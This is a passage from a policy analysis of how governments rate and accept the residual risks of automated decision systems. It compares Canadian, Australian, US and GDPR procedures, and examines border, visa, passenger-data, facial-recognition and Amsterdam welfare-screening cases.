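The last row covers about half of the Level IV band. A system in that row could affect people permanently without approval from anyone outside the department.

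The deduction also isn't tied to the harm that produced the score. If a model wrongly flags too many people, an audit trail and a completed privacy assessment both count towards the 15% deduction, though neither corrects a wrong flag. A department could score nothing on consultation and still earn 67 of the 77 points, or 87%, enough for the full deduction. Since the full deduction applies at 62 points and there is none below that, a team that cares mainly about its level has a reason to collect the easiest 62.

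A fixed deduction at least limits the credit a department can claim, because it can never lower a system by more than one level. With an ordinary matrix, an assessor can move a harm from red to green by promising enough safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also specifies that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not lower that level, and that only a new assessment with updated information can lower it.

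Published assessments give little idea of how often the deduction matters. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, reported a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 for a Level II system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for a Level I model that handles unemployment insurance claims. Neither system received the deduction, but two cases can't show what is typical. Comparing scores across years is also risky, because an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had a maximum of 126. A raw score of 80 would have been 63% of the maximum then and is 47% now.

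### Australia, the United States and the GDPR

Canada determines who must approve a system using a score that already includes some credit for safeguards. Other governments use the initial risk rating, the type of use or the residual risk rating, and each choice creates a different incentive.

Version 2.0 of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect on 15 December 2025 and phases in its duties. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the federal government, publishes an accompanying AI impact assessment tool. An official first rates several kinds of harm, such as unfair discrimination and loss of privacy, on a grid of likelihood and consequence. If every rating is low, the assessment can usually end there, but any medium or high rating requires the full assessment. A designated board or senior executive must oversee high-risk uses,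 and the agency using the AI must report them to the Digital Transformation Agency.

Because the first screening uses the initial rating, an agency can't avoid the full assessment by promising safeguards. Low scores elsewhere also can't hide a serious harm, as they can in Canada, where scores are added together. But officials have to place each harm on the grid themselves, so they again have to interpret vague words and choose which event the likelihood describes. The officials who approve the assessment usually work for the agency that wants the system. The policy excludes defence and the national intelligence community.

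In the United States, the requirements depend on what the system is used for. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it as part of the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must do so in writing.

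Agencies had one year to comply. An agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices. However, its chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary.

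This approach has no score to adjust, so a team that wants fewer duties has to dispute the system's category or get a waiver. The border authority could claim that the officer's judgement is the principal basis for an inspection and that the model's flag is only one input. That would be a poor description of how the decision is made if officers uphold almost every flag. The duty to stop non-compliant AI is stricter than anything in Canada's questionnaire, but waivers are available for "critical operations", a phrase that border and police agencies can apply to much of their work, and the official who grants a waiver belongs to the agency that benefits.

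The GDPR gives the strongest role to an outside body, the data protection authority. Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the authority before it starts processing personal data if its impact assessment shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Data protection authorities apply this duty to high residual risk, following the law's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), which describe a high risk that the organisation cannot mitigate by reasonable means. Read literally, however, the wording of Article 36 refers to the initial risk.

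If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, plus another six in complex cases. Time spent waiting for information doesn't count. The authority can also use its ordinary powers, including banning the processing. If it doesn't respond, that doesn't count as approval, and it can still intervene later. Police forces have a similar duty under a separate directive, with a shorter deadline.

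The border authority's ratings show why a project team might want to avoid this. With only the officers' check in place, the residual rating is high, so the authority would have to consult and might wait 14 weeks or more. If it also promised to limit most inspections to a short interview, the rating would fall to medium. It could then start at once, before any inspection records could show whether officers kept the promise.

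| Rules | What decides the level of scrutiny | Who decides at the highest level | Easiest way to less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Raw score, less any deduction | Treasury Board | Reach 62 mitigation points |
| Australia | Initial rating of each harm | A board or senior executive in the agency | Rate every harm as low |
| United States | Type of use | The agency, which reports waivers to the president's budget office | Argue that the AI isn't the principal basis, or obtain a waiver |
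| GDPR | Residual risk | Data protection authority | Claim enough safeguards to fall below high |

One of these incentives would disappear if the initial rating determined who approves the system and the residual rating determined whether it may run. A team would gain nothing by exaggerating its safeguards before the approver saw them, but it would still have a reason to build good ones, because the approver could refuse a system with too much residual risk. The team might still understate the initial rating.

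### What organisations assess in practice

These procedures assume that the people filling in the form know which rights are at stake. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in December 2025, reports on whether they do. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA researchers carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews about education, employment and law enforcement.

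None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance and risks to the business, and some tested for bias. More people knew about discrimination than in the interviews FRA published in 2020, but this hadn't necessarily led to better assessments. For example, one employer's internal tests for gender and age bias raised awareness but didn't lead to any new procedures.

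The gaps were largest for the rights most specific to each field. Nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right of defence, and nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education. A deployer of a tool that helps officials search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin said it was an "unspoken premise" that the tool didn't compromise the right to asylum. An assessor who takes this for granted won't enter the risk in a register, so it won't be scored under any method.

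The safeguards were just as uneven. Those that interviewees named ranged from data governance to external audits, but they did not systematically address the risks interviewees had identified. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight, which FRA warns can't be the only solution. They also had few examples or studies of effective safeguards to draw on. One provider said customers showed too little interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

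The study is too small to give reliable percentages, and the interviews took place before the AI Act's duties or official templates were in place. Some organisations will have improved since. Nothing in the interviews suggests that the organisations were hiding risks to rights, but many didn't know how to look for them. Having someone more senior sign won't fix that if they rely on the same assessment.

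### Why ratings come out too low

The team that wants a system usually also scores its risk. There is some justification for this, because the team knows the data, the software and the intended use better than anyone else. But it has also spent money on the project and may have promised ministers a launch date. It can reach a convenient rating without lying by resolving each close question in its own favour, and a form with 65 questions may have many close ones.

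The AI Act relies on self-assessment in several places. Providers of most systems listed in Annex III check their own compliance, and deployers can carry out their own FRIA. A provider may also decide that a listed system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. FRA found that people interviewed about the same system sometimes disagreed about its classification. When a classification is open to honest disagreement, a provider can choose the lower-risk one, which costs less.

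Risk hacking exploits a similar choice between methods. Gasiola and colleagues explain that providers and deployers gain from a lower classification because the Act's obligations grow with risk. Regulators may prefer a higher classification because it lets them examine more systems. If lawmakers let regulated organisations choose the method, Gasiola and colleagues expect some of them to use it to get around the rules.

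Risk hacking resembles a known problem in science, where a researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that gives a striking result. Suppose an authority can choose among four defensible methods, and each has a 30% chance of rating a truly high-risk system as medium. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one method makes this error is 76%. In practice the methods would tend to agree, which would lower the figure, but it would stay above 30% unless they always agreed.

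This is hard to detect because every statement on the form may be true, for example when the border authority reports the chance per crossing instead of the annual count. An auditor who checked only the figures would find no error, so they would also have to ask when the authority chose its method and what results the other methods would have given.

The people exposed to the risk could challenge a convenient choice, but they seldom take part. Under the GDPR, organisations must seek the views of affected people or their representatives only "where appropriate", which gives them wide discretion not to. Consultation is even harder at a border, where many travellers are foreigners who can't vote in the country, have no organisation to speak for them and may never return. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports that participants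 saw the government's approach to consultation during assessments as inconsistent.

Deployers that have to carry out a FRIA must generally register a summary of its findings in a public EU database, but FRA notes an exception for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The exception removes another check, because newspapers and refugee charities can't criticise summaries they haven't seen. Outside scrutiny matters more than usual in these areas because people often can't choose another provider or refuse to be assessed. Data protection authorities will generally supervise these systems, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents when they need them, but some of the authorities told FRA in earlier research that they lacked the resources for their existing work.

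Some secrecy is justified. IRCC states in its assessment that its rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. If the border authority published the exact combination of travel history and watch-list matches that triggers a flag, smugglers could plan around it. That risk doesn't justify withholding the number of people wrongly held, the clearance rate or the results for each nationality. Agencies in this field can evidently publish their assessments, since the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists some from the border agency and IRCC.

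### Remedies and the evidence for them

Canada's main protection against a biased score is peer review, which is compulsory from Level II upwards. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check the department's answers against its documents to confirm the impact level. This is the right place to start, because the level determines every other duty. If reviewers find a discrepancy that requires a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it.

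The reviewers have limited independence from the department. The department finds and chooses them, checks them for conflicts of interest and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and advises against two departments reviewing each other's systems. The reviewers can't stop a system, and the department can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason. It may also publish a summary instead of the full review. Level I systems get no review, so a department that underrates a system's risk enough to place it at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the error.

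The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than an interference with privacy, so the effect on AI assessments could well be smaller. Canada's arrangement is close to the one that performed badly in Gujarat, in which the audited body chooses and pays its auditor.

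Fixing and publishing the criteria in advance is the most direct remedy for risk hacking. If every border authority had to count people harmed per year and use the same bands, none could switch to the chance per crossing after seeing the result. Canada's government already publishes one set of weights for all its departments, but this lets everyone see exactly how many points the deduction requires, and nobody can detect a wrong answer from the weights alone. A common method could also be a bad one, and then every department would make the same mistake.

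Canadian departments are publishing more assessments, though progress has been slow. In the scheme's early years, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had filed only one. By August 2024 they had published 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), which also noted that the process relies on self-assessment. Without a count of the systems that should have been assessed, nobody can tell whether 22 represents good compliance. The number also doesn't show whether any department changed or abandoned a system because it had to publish.

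Consultation is most useful before anyone assigns a rating, because people who have been through an inspection may know of harms that officials haven't listed. For example, a refugee organisation could tell the border authority that some travellers stop carrying medical letters on their phones because they expect a search, and the authority could add this to its register. Consultation is a weaker check on the rating, since officials can listen and leave the score unchanged. The authority should therefore publish what people told it and what it changed as a result. Neither the Canadian material nor FRA's interviews measured whether consultation changes ratings.

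The power to refuse is the only remedy that can directly stop a system whose sponsors want to continue. Canada's Treasury Board has this power over Level IV systems, and Europe's data protection authorities have it under the GDPR. In both cases the power depends on a rating that the sponsors produce, so a data protection authority may never hear about a system that its owner has rated as medium risk.

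Random checks would reduce this problem. If the authority examined one in ten assessments that organisations had rated below high, an agency that underrated five systems would have about a 41% chance of having at least one of them examined. The examiner would need to see the estimates behind the rating, including the results under other reasonable methods. Such checks cost far less than examining every assessment, and the repeated measurements in Gujarat used the same principle.

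Governments could also test whether their reviewers catch a rating that is too low. Canada's peer reviewers already confirm each impact level first, so the government could publish how often they change it. If they almost never changed it, the departments might be scoring accurately or the reviewers might be missing errors. To find out which, the government could give reviewers an assessment with known mistakes in it, just as the border authority can test its officers with flags it knows to be wrong.

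## Decisions on acceptable risk in border control

Judges, campaigners and journalists have examined the residual risks of several border systems, usually after someone sued or leaked a document. The outcomes have not matched the systems' error rates. A European scheme survived a court challenge even though most of its matches were wrong, while the British government withdrew a visa tool before a court heard the case against it.

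### Air passenger data

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send a national passenger information unit their booking data on every passenger who flies into or out of the EU. The unit's software checks the data against databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme. Belgium's Constitutional Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive was compatible with fundamental rights.

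The judges in the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) knew that staff who individually reviewed the software's matches in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five out of six people to be wrongly matched. At best, one flag in six was correct, which is about ten times the rate of one in 63 in the invented border model.

The Court found that, apart from the harm of wrong matches, scanning everyone's data was a serious interference with privacy, because booking data can reveal travel habits, relationships, finances and even health. It added that there can be an interference even if no one is inconvenienced.

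The Court then applied the proportionality test. It accepted that fighting terrorism and serious crime could justify a serious interference. The Court found that wrong matches and missed suspects made the scheme less suitable for that aim but not unsuitable, because it had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. It held that, because so many matches were wrong, the scheme's suitability depended essentially on whether the human review worked properly.

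To keep the scheme within what was strictly necessary, the Court read a series of limits into the directive.

| Problem | What the Court required |
|---|---|
| Most matches are wrong | A person reviews each match before the unit passes it on, and the reviewer's conclusion takes priority over the software's |
| Reviewers may judge inconsistently | Clear, objective review criteria, and records that allow others to check the reviews |
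| Neutral-looking criteria may disadvantage a protected group | No direct or indirect discrimination, and criteria that count evidence in a passenger's favour as well as against |
| Nobody may be able to explain a match | No self-learning software that can change its own criteria without human review |
| Police may use the data for other purposes | Only terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel |
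| Passengers can't challenge what they don't understand | An explanation of how the criteria work, though not necessarily the criteria themselves |

Passenger data is better protected on flights within the EU. According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country can't collect passenger data from all of these flights unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The Court also ruled that governments can't keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may keep only the data of passengers they have objective grounds to suspect.

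EU lawmakers had accepted the remaining risk when they passed the directive, and the Court upheld their decision subject to these conditions. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the Belgian law the following year.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the error rate should have been enough to show the scheme was unsuitable. It also objects that the Court set no minimum accuracy and overlooked reviewers' tendency to agree with the software. The accuracy objection is strong, because a scheme with 99 wrong matches in every 100 could meet all the conditions in the table.

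The five-in-six figure is also a poor measure of how well the reviewers work, since it counts only the matches they rejected. Suppose the software identifies 6,000 people, and reviewers reject 5,000 and pass 1,000 on to the police. If 500 of those 1,000 were misidentified, the software was wrong about 92% of the time, not 83%. Those 500 errors are the residual risk, and a count of rejections leaves them out. To estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, a unit would have to follow up the cases it passed on, or test the reviewers with matches it knew to be wrong.

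It is unclear whether the Court's ban on self-learning software covers systems like the invented border model. The ban might not cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because such a model doesn't change its own criteria. But the Court also objected that nobody may be able to work out why an AI program produced a match, in which case reviewers couldn't check the reasons for it and passengers couldn't challenge them. That objection still applies to a frozen model, because freezing it doesn't make its matches easier to explain.

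### Accuracy limits in the Entry/Exit System

EU law does set a minimum accuracy for another border system, the Entry/Exit System. It records non-EU nationals on short stays each time they enter or leave 29 European countries, and identifies them by face and fingerprints. The system started in October 2025 and reached every external border crossing point on 10 April 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) limits how often the matching may fail.

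The limits cover both verification and identification. In verification, the software compares a traveller with the record stored under their own identity. In identification, it searches everyone's records, for example to check whether a new arrival has already registered under another name. In both, a stricter threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more correct ones, so the decision fixes the rate of wrong matches and sets a maximum for missed ones.

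The table converts the limits into errors per year.

| Check | Error | Limit | Number of checks assumed | Errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification by face | Genuine traveller not recognised | Under 1% | 210 million crossings | Up to 2.1 million |
| Verification by fingerprint | Genuine traveller not recognised | Under 0.5% | 210 million crossings | Up to 1.05 million |
| Verification | Impostor accepted | 0.05% | 10,000 impostors | 5 |
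| Identification | Someone else's record returned | 0.1% | 32 million searches | About 32,000 |
| Identification by face and fingerprint | Existing record missed | Under 1% | 10,000 people registered under another name | Up to 100 |

Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, gave the 210 million figure as the total for the system's first year. Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026) reports it as entries. But in August, The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) had reported 160 million entries and exits, so the later total almost certainly includes exits. The table assumes one check per crossing.

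Current traffic is heavier than the first-year total suggests, because the system was only partly in use for half of that year. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System* reports 52 million crossings by 10 April, which leaves about 158 million for the next 172 days. At that pace, a full year would bring about 335 million crossings and up to 3.4 million failed face checks. These estimates are probably too high, because the 172 days include the summer peak.

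The number of identification searches is a rougher estimate. Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* (2026) reports that fingerprint checks against EU databases rose to about 87,000 a day, or 32 million a year. Some of these may not be searches of the Entry/Exit System. The figures of 10,000 impostors and 10,000 repeat registrations are invented, because nobody can count the people who get through undetected.

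The 0.05% rate applies only to impostors. Nearly all of the 210 million crossings a year are made by people travelling on their own passports, so multiplying the two figures to get 105,000 impostors a year is meaningless.

The 32,000 wrong identifications in the table may matter more than the 2.1 million failed face checks. A traveller whom the software fails to recognise can usually try again or go to an officer, which takes minutes. A traveller whose search returns a stranger's record may appear to be using two identities, and could face hours of questioning or a refusal. The decision limits error rates but does not address how each error affects people.

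The meaning of the 0.1% also depends on the denominator. The regulation that created the system defines the false positive rate as the share of returned matches that belong to someone else. The Commission's measuring procedure instead removes a traveller's own record, searches the rest and counts any match as false, which suggests a rate per search. Suppose 20,000 of the 32 million searches correctly find an earlier record. A rate of 0.1% per search would allow about 32,000 wrong matches, while 0.1% of returned matches would allow only about 20.

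The decision sets identification limits for fingerprints and for face and fingerprints together, but none for a face alone. Some travellers, such as young children, are exempt from fingerprinting, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the system, counted 492,345 exemptions by the end of 2025. The decision also sets no separate limits for different groups of travellers, so the software could meet the limits on average while failing much more often on older people or people with dark skin.

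The limits also do not cover mistakes in the travel record itself. EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026) describes complaints from dozens of readers of the consumer magazine Which? whose exits were missing from the system. An officer could then wrongly conclude that someone had overstayed, even if the face match was accurate.

The Commission adopted the limits after an opinion from the EDPS and with the support of a committee of member states, more than six years before the system started. eu-LISA must measure accuracy at least monthly on a representative sample. The limits are therefore the closest in these cases to an acceptability criterion fixed in advance, and anyone with the measurements could check whether the software meets them. But the decision doesn't explain why 1% is acceptable and 2% is not, and its monitoring rules don't specify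 what happens if the software exceeds a limit.

### Visa triage in Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada and the United Kingdom both used software to sort visa applications, while officers made the final decisions. The Canadian tool handles visitor visa applications from abroad. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, it automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications, using rules drawn partly from officers and partly from data analysis. An officer then decides whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and whether to grant the visa. According to a government statement to Parliament on openparliament.ca, officers review the remaining applications, and only an officer can refuse one.

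IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, states that the tool's assessment was published in January 2022 with a rating of Level II, or moderate. The safeguards IRCC cites are a review for discriminatory effects, privacy and security measures in the design, and officers' power to overturn the tool's eligibility decisions.

IRCC's October 2023 assessment covers software that finds patterns in data and automates parts of the workflow. The assessment scored 52 and earned no deduction. That score is 41% of the questionnaire's earlier maximum and 31% of the current one, both within Level II, and the 15% deduction would not have changed the level. Software may make the final decision at Level II, so IRCC's rule that only officers can refuse a visa gives applicants more protection than the score requires.

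The outside review of the visitor visa tool is weaker. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* includes a peer review that Canada's National Research Council prepared in 2018, the year before the directive took effect, and acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything the directive requires.

Because the tool can approve eligibility but can't refuse anyone, most of its remaining harm falls on people it doesn't approve. Suppose it approves 60% of applicants from one country and 20% of equally qualified applicants from another. If approved applications take 10 days and the rest take 40, the average wait is 22 days for the first country and 34 for the second. A review for discrimination should therefore compare both waiting times and refusals by nationality.

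From 2015, the British Home Office used a tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality, and kept a secret list of nationalities it treated as higher risk. Applicants rated red faced closer scrutiny, longer waits and a higher chance of refusal. The Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated work and that officers decided each case.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the campaign group Foxglove. They argued that it discriminated by race and that past refusals helped keep nationalities on the list. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally likely to be ineligible, but officers refuse 20% from the country rated red and 10% from the one rated green because they examine the red files more closely. If the Home Office updates its list from refusal rates, the red country will appear twice as risky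 and stay red.

The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before the hearing. It promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and said its interim process would ignore nationality. It didn't admit discrimination, and no judge ruled on the claim, so the case doesn't establish that sorting by nationality is always unlawful. British equality law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration. The withdrawal suggests that the Home Office doubted it could defend the tool, though it may also have wanted to avoid revealing how the tool worked.

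Since officers made the final decision in both countries, human review can't explain why only one tool stayed in use. A more important difference is that officers in Canada received some applications with part of the work already done in the applicant's favour, while officers in Britain received some with a red label that could influence their decision, even though they were supposed to correct wrong labels.

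### iBorderCtrl's unpublished assessments

iBorderCtrl was a research project that the EU funded from 2016 to 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, and software looked for signs of lying in their facial movements. Even a lie detector that seemed accurate would do badly at a border. If it judged 85% of liars and 85% of truthful people correctly, and ten million arrivals included 1,000 liars, it would catch 850 of them and wrongly accuse about 1.5 million other travellers.

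The project produced ethics and legal assessments, but the public couldn't read them in full. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for these and other project documents, but the agency withheld many of them to protect the developers' commercial interests. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* summarises the litigation that followed.

In 2021 the EU's General Court gave Breyer a partial victory. The agency had to reconsider releasing legal and ethical material that wasn't specific to the project, but it could withhold much of the rest. EDRi welcomed the judgment in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. According to *EU*, a statement from the free expression group ARTICLE 19, the General Court had found that the harm to commercial interests outweighed the public interest in documents about such an early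 stage of the project. Breyer appealed for fuller access, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeal in September 2023.

There is a case for some secrecy in research, since companies may not join a project if competitors can read their designs, and the people in the trials were volunteers. That case is weaker for ethics and legal assessments. A competitor gains little from learning why a lawyer considers lie detection lawful, but a traveller who might face the system later has good reason to want to know. Even though the unpublished assessments may have been excellent, they can't justify the risk to people who aren't allowed to read them.

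The project ended without putting the system into regular use at a border. The AI Act lists lie detectors used there as high-risk but doesn't ban them, so an authority could use one if other EU and national law allowed it and the system met the Act's requirements.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration officers use to identify people by photographing their face or fingerprints. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed it, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it inside the country. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* records that the news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. A leaked email had told ICE officers to use it on people whose identity they didn't know. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) classes the app as "high-impact",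 the federal category with the strictest requirements.

ICE began using the app before completing its impact assessment. In January 2026, about seven months after the leaked email, FedScoop reported that the agency was still working on the assessment and had not yet identified the app's potential impacts. ICE was also still developing monitoring to alert it to violations of privacy and civil liberties. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants Was Deployed Without Required Privacy* points out that the rules already required an assessment before deployment when ICE began using the app.

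ICE could reply that its deadline for meeting the federal minimum practices was April 2026. That might excuse the missing paperwork for a few months, but it gives no reason to think the risk was acceptable. An agency that hasn't identified the possible harms can't have decided whether what remains of them is tolerable. (The January inventory can't show whether ICE met the April deadline.)

The privacy paperwork was incomplete too. Before Mobile Fortify came into use, CBP and ICE prepared a threshold analysis, a short form used to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. The privacy group EPIC (2025), writing with other organisations, notes that a full assessment was required according to the form, but that ICE hadn't carried one out specifically for the app. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* calls the form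 "just strong enough to move fast".

CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring in place for the app, while ICE reported that it was still developing its own monitoring for the same app. These answers could both be true, because CBP had mainly used biometric checks at ports of entry, where travellers usually present a document and stand still for a camera. An officer on a street may have a poor photograph and no document to compare it with. CBP's experience at the border is therefore weak evidence that the app is safe when ICE uses it.

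The size of the database makes errors more likely. EPIC cites a 404 Media report that the app draws on 200 million images. A threshold that wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million would return about 200 wrong candidates in each search. The app's real threshold may be much stricter, but accuracy in comparing two photographs doesn't guarantee accuracy in searching a large database.

The Wikipedia article *Mobile Fortify* describes an encounter in which officers scanned a woman twice and the app returned two different names. Her lawyers said both were wrong, and at least one must have been. A single case can't establish an error rate, but monitoring should catch incidents like this. The article adds that ICE doesn't let people decline a scan and stores the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. This interference is certain for everyone scanned, whether or not the match is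 correct.

### Why some of these risks were easier to defend

The passenger data scheme had a very high error rate, but governments could tell a court what the rate was and what happened after a wrong match. Someone had to review the software's result before it could reach the police. With Mobile Fortify, the officer who receives the match may be standing in front of the person and deciding whether to detain them. A review away from the encounter, before anyone acts, is easier to test and gives an innocent person more protection.

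It also matters when officials decide what risk is acceptable. The Commission published its accuracy limits years before the first traveller used the Entry/Exit System, so it couldn't have chosen them to fit the results. ICE was still identifying possible impacts while officers were scanning people, so stopping would have meant taking away a tool they already relied on.

However, a risk that survives legal scrutiny isn't necessarily acceptable. The CJEU decided whether the directive could be lawful, not whether each national unit's reviewers were competent. Courts also rule only on cases that someone brings, and a traveller who doesn't know that software flagged them has no reason to sue.

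### ETIAS and the AI Act's long transition

The next large decision of this kind concerns ETIAS, the travel authorisation that the EU plans to require from visitors who don't need a visa. In May 2026, its launch was still scheduled for the last quarter of the year (VisasNews, 2026). The 2018 regulation that established ETIAS provides for an algorithm, called the screening rules, that compares each application with risk indicators. The indicators can combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

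A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the indicators after consulting a screening board, and a separate board advises on fundamental rights. The regulation bans indicators based on characteristics such as race, ethnic origin or religion. If an application matches an indicator, staff in a member state must assess it individually and can't refuse it because of the match alone.

These safeguards resemble the ones the CJEU required for passenger data, and they too set no maximum for wrong matches. Suppose ETIAS receives 30 million applications a year and the indicators flag 1% of them. If five in six flags were wrong, as with passenger data, 250,000 people a year would wait for a manual assessment they didn't need. The indicators also draw on statistics about refusals and overstays, which could create the loop that critics saw in the British tool. The passenger data judgment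 interprets a different law, but its reasoning on indirect discrimination and unexplainable software rests on the EU's Charter, which also applies to ETIAS.

The AI Act will add little for several years. Article 111 gives AI components of the large EU databases listed in Annex X until 31 December 2030 to comply, provided they enter service before 2 August 2027. That deadline falls about three years after the Act's duties for other border systems begin. The list includes the Entry/Exit System, ETIAS and the databases for visas and asylum seekers' fingerprints. If the ETIAS screening rules are fixed rules written entirely by people, they may not count as AI under the Act. The August 2027 cut-off gives agencies a reason to put components that do count into service early, before anyone has to judge their residual risk under Article 9.

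## Decisions on acceptable risk in welfare and policing

Welfare offices and police forces also use software to decide whom to investigate, and some have left a fuller record of how they judged the risk. Amsterdam built a model to screen benefit applications, let journalists test it, and abandoned it after a pilot. Courts ruled against a Dutch fraud-detection law and a Welsh police force's use of face recognition. British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches to reduce bias, but lowered it again a month later.

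### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

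The city followed most of the advice in the usual guides. It chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score. The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and earlier benefits but left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, lists assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights. According to the entry, these assessments identified the residual risks, but it does not list those risks or give the city's reasons for accepting them.

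One employee reviewed each of the model's flags, a second investigated if necessary, and a third decided on the benefit. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, adds that the first employee used a checklist of six questions and that applicants could opt out of the model, though none did. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission (of which Çapkurt is vice-chair) and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

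In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights and only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the developers responded by removing potentially discriminatory variables. This addressed the objection about age, but not the objection that the whole project was disproportionate.

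### Measuring and correcting the bias

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results for different groups and calculated several fairness measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
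|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

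To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

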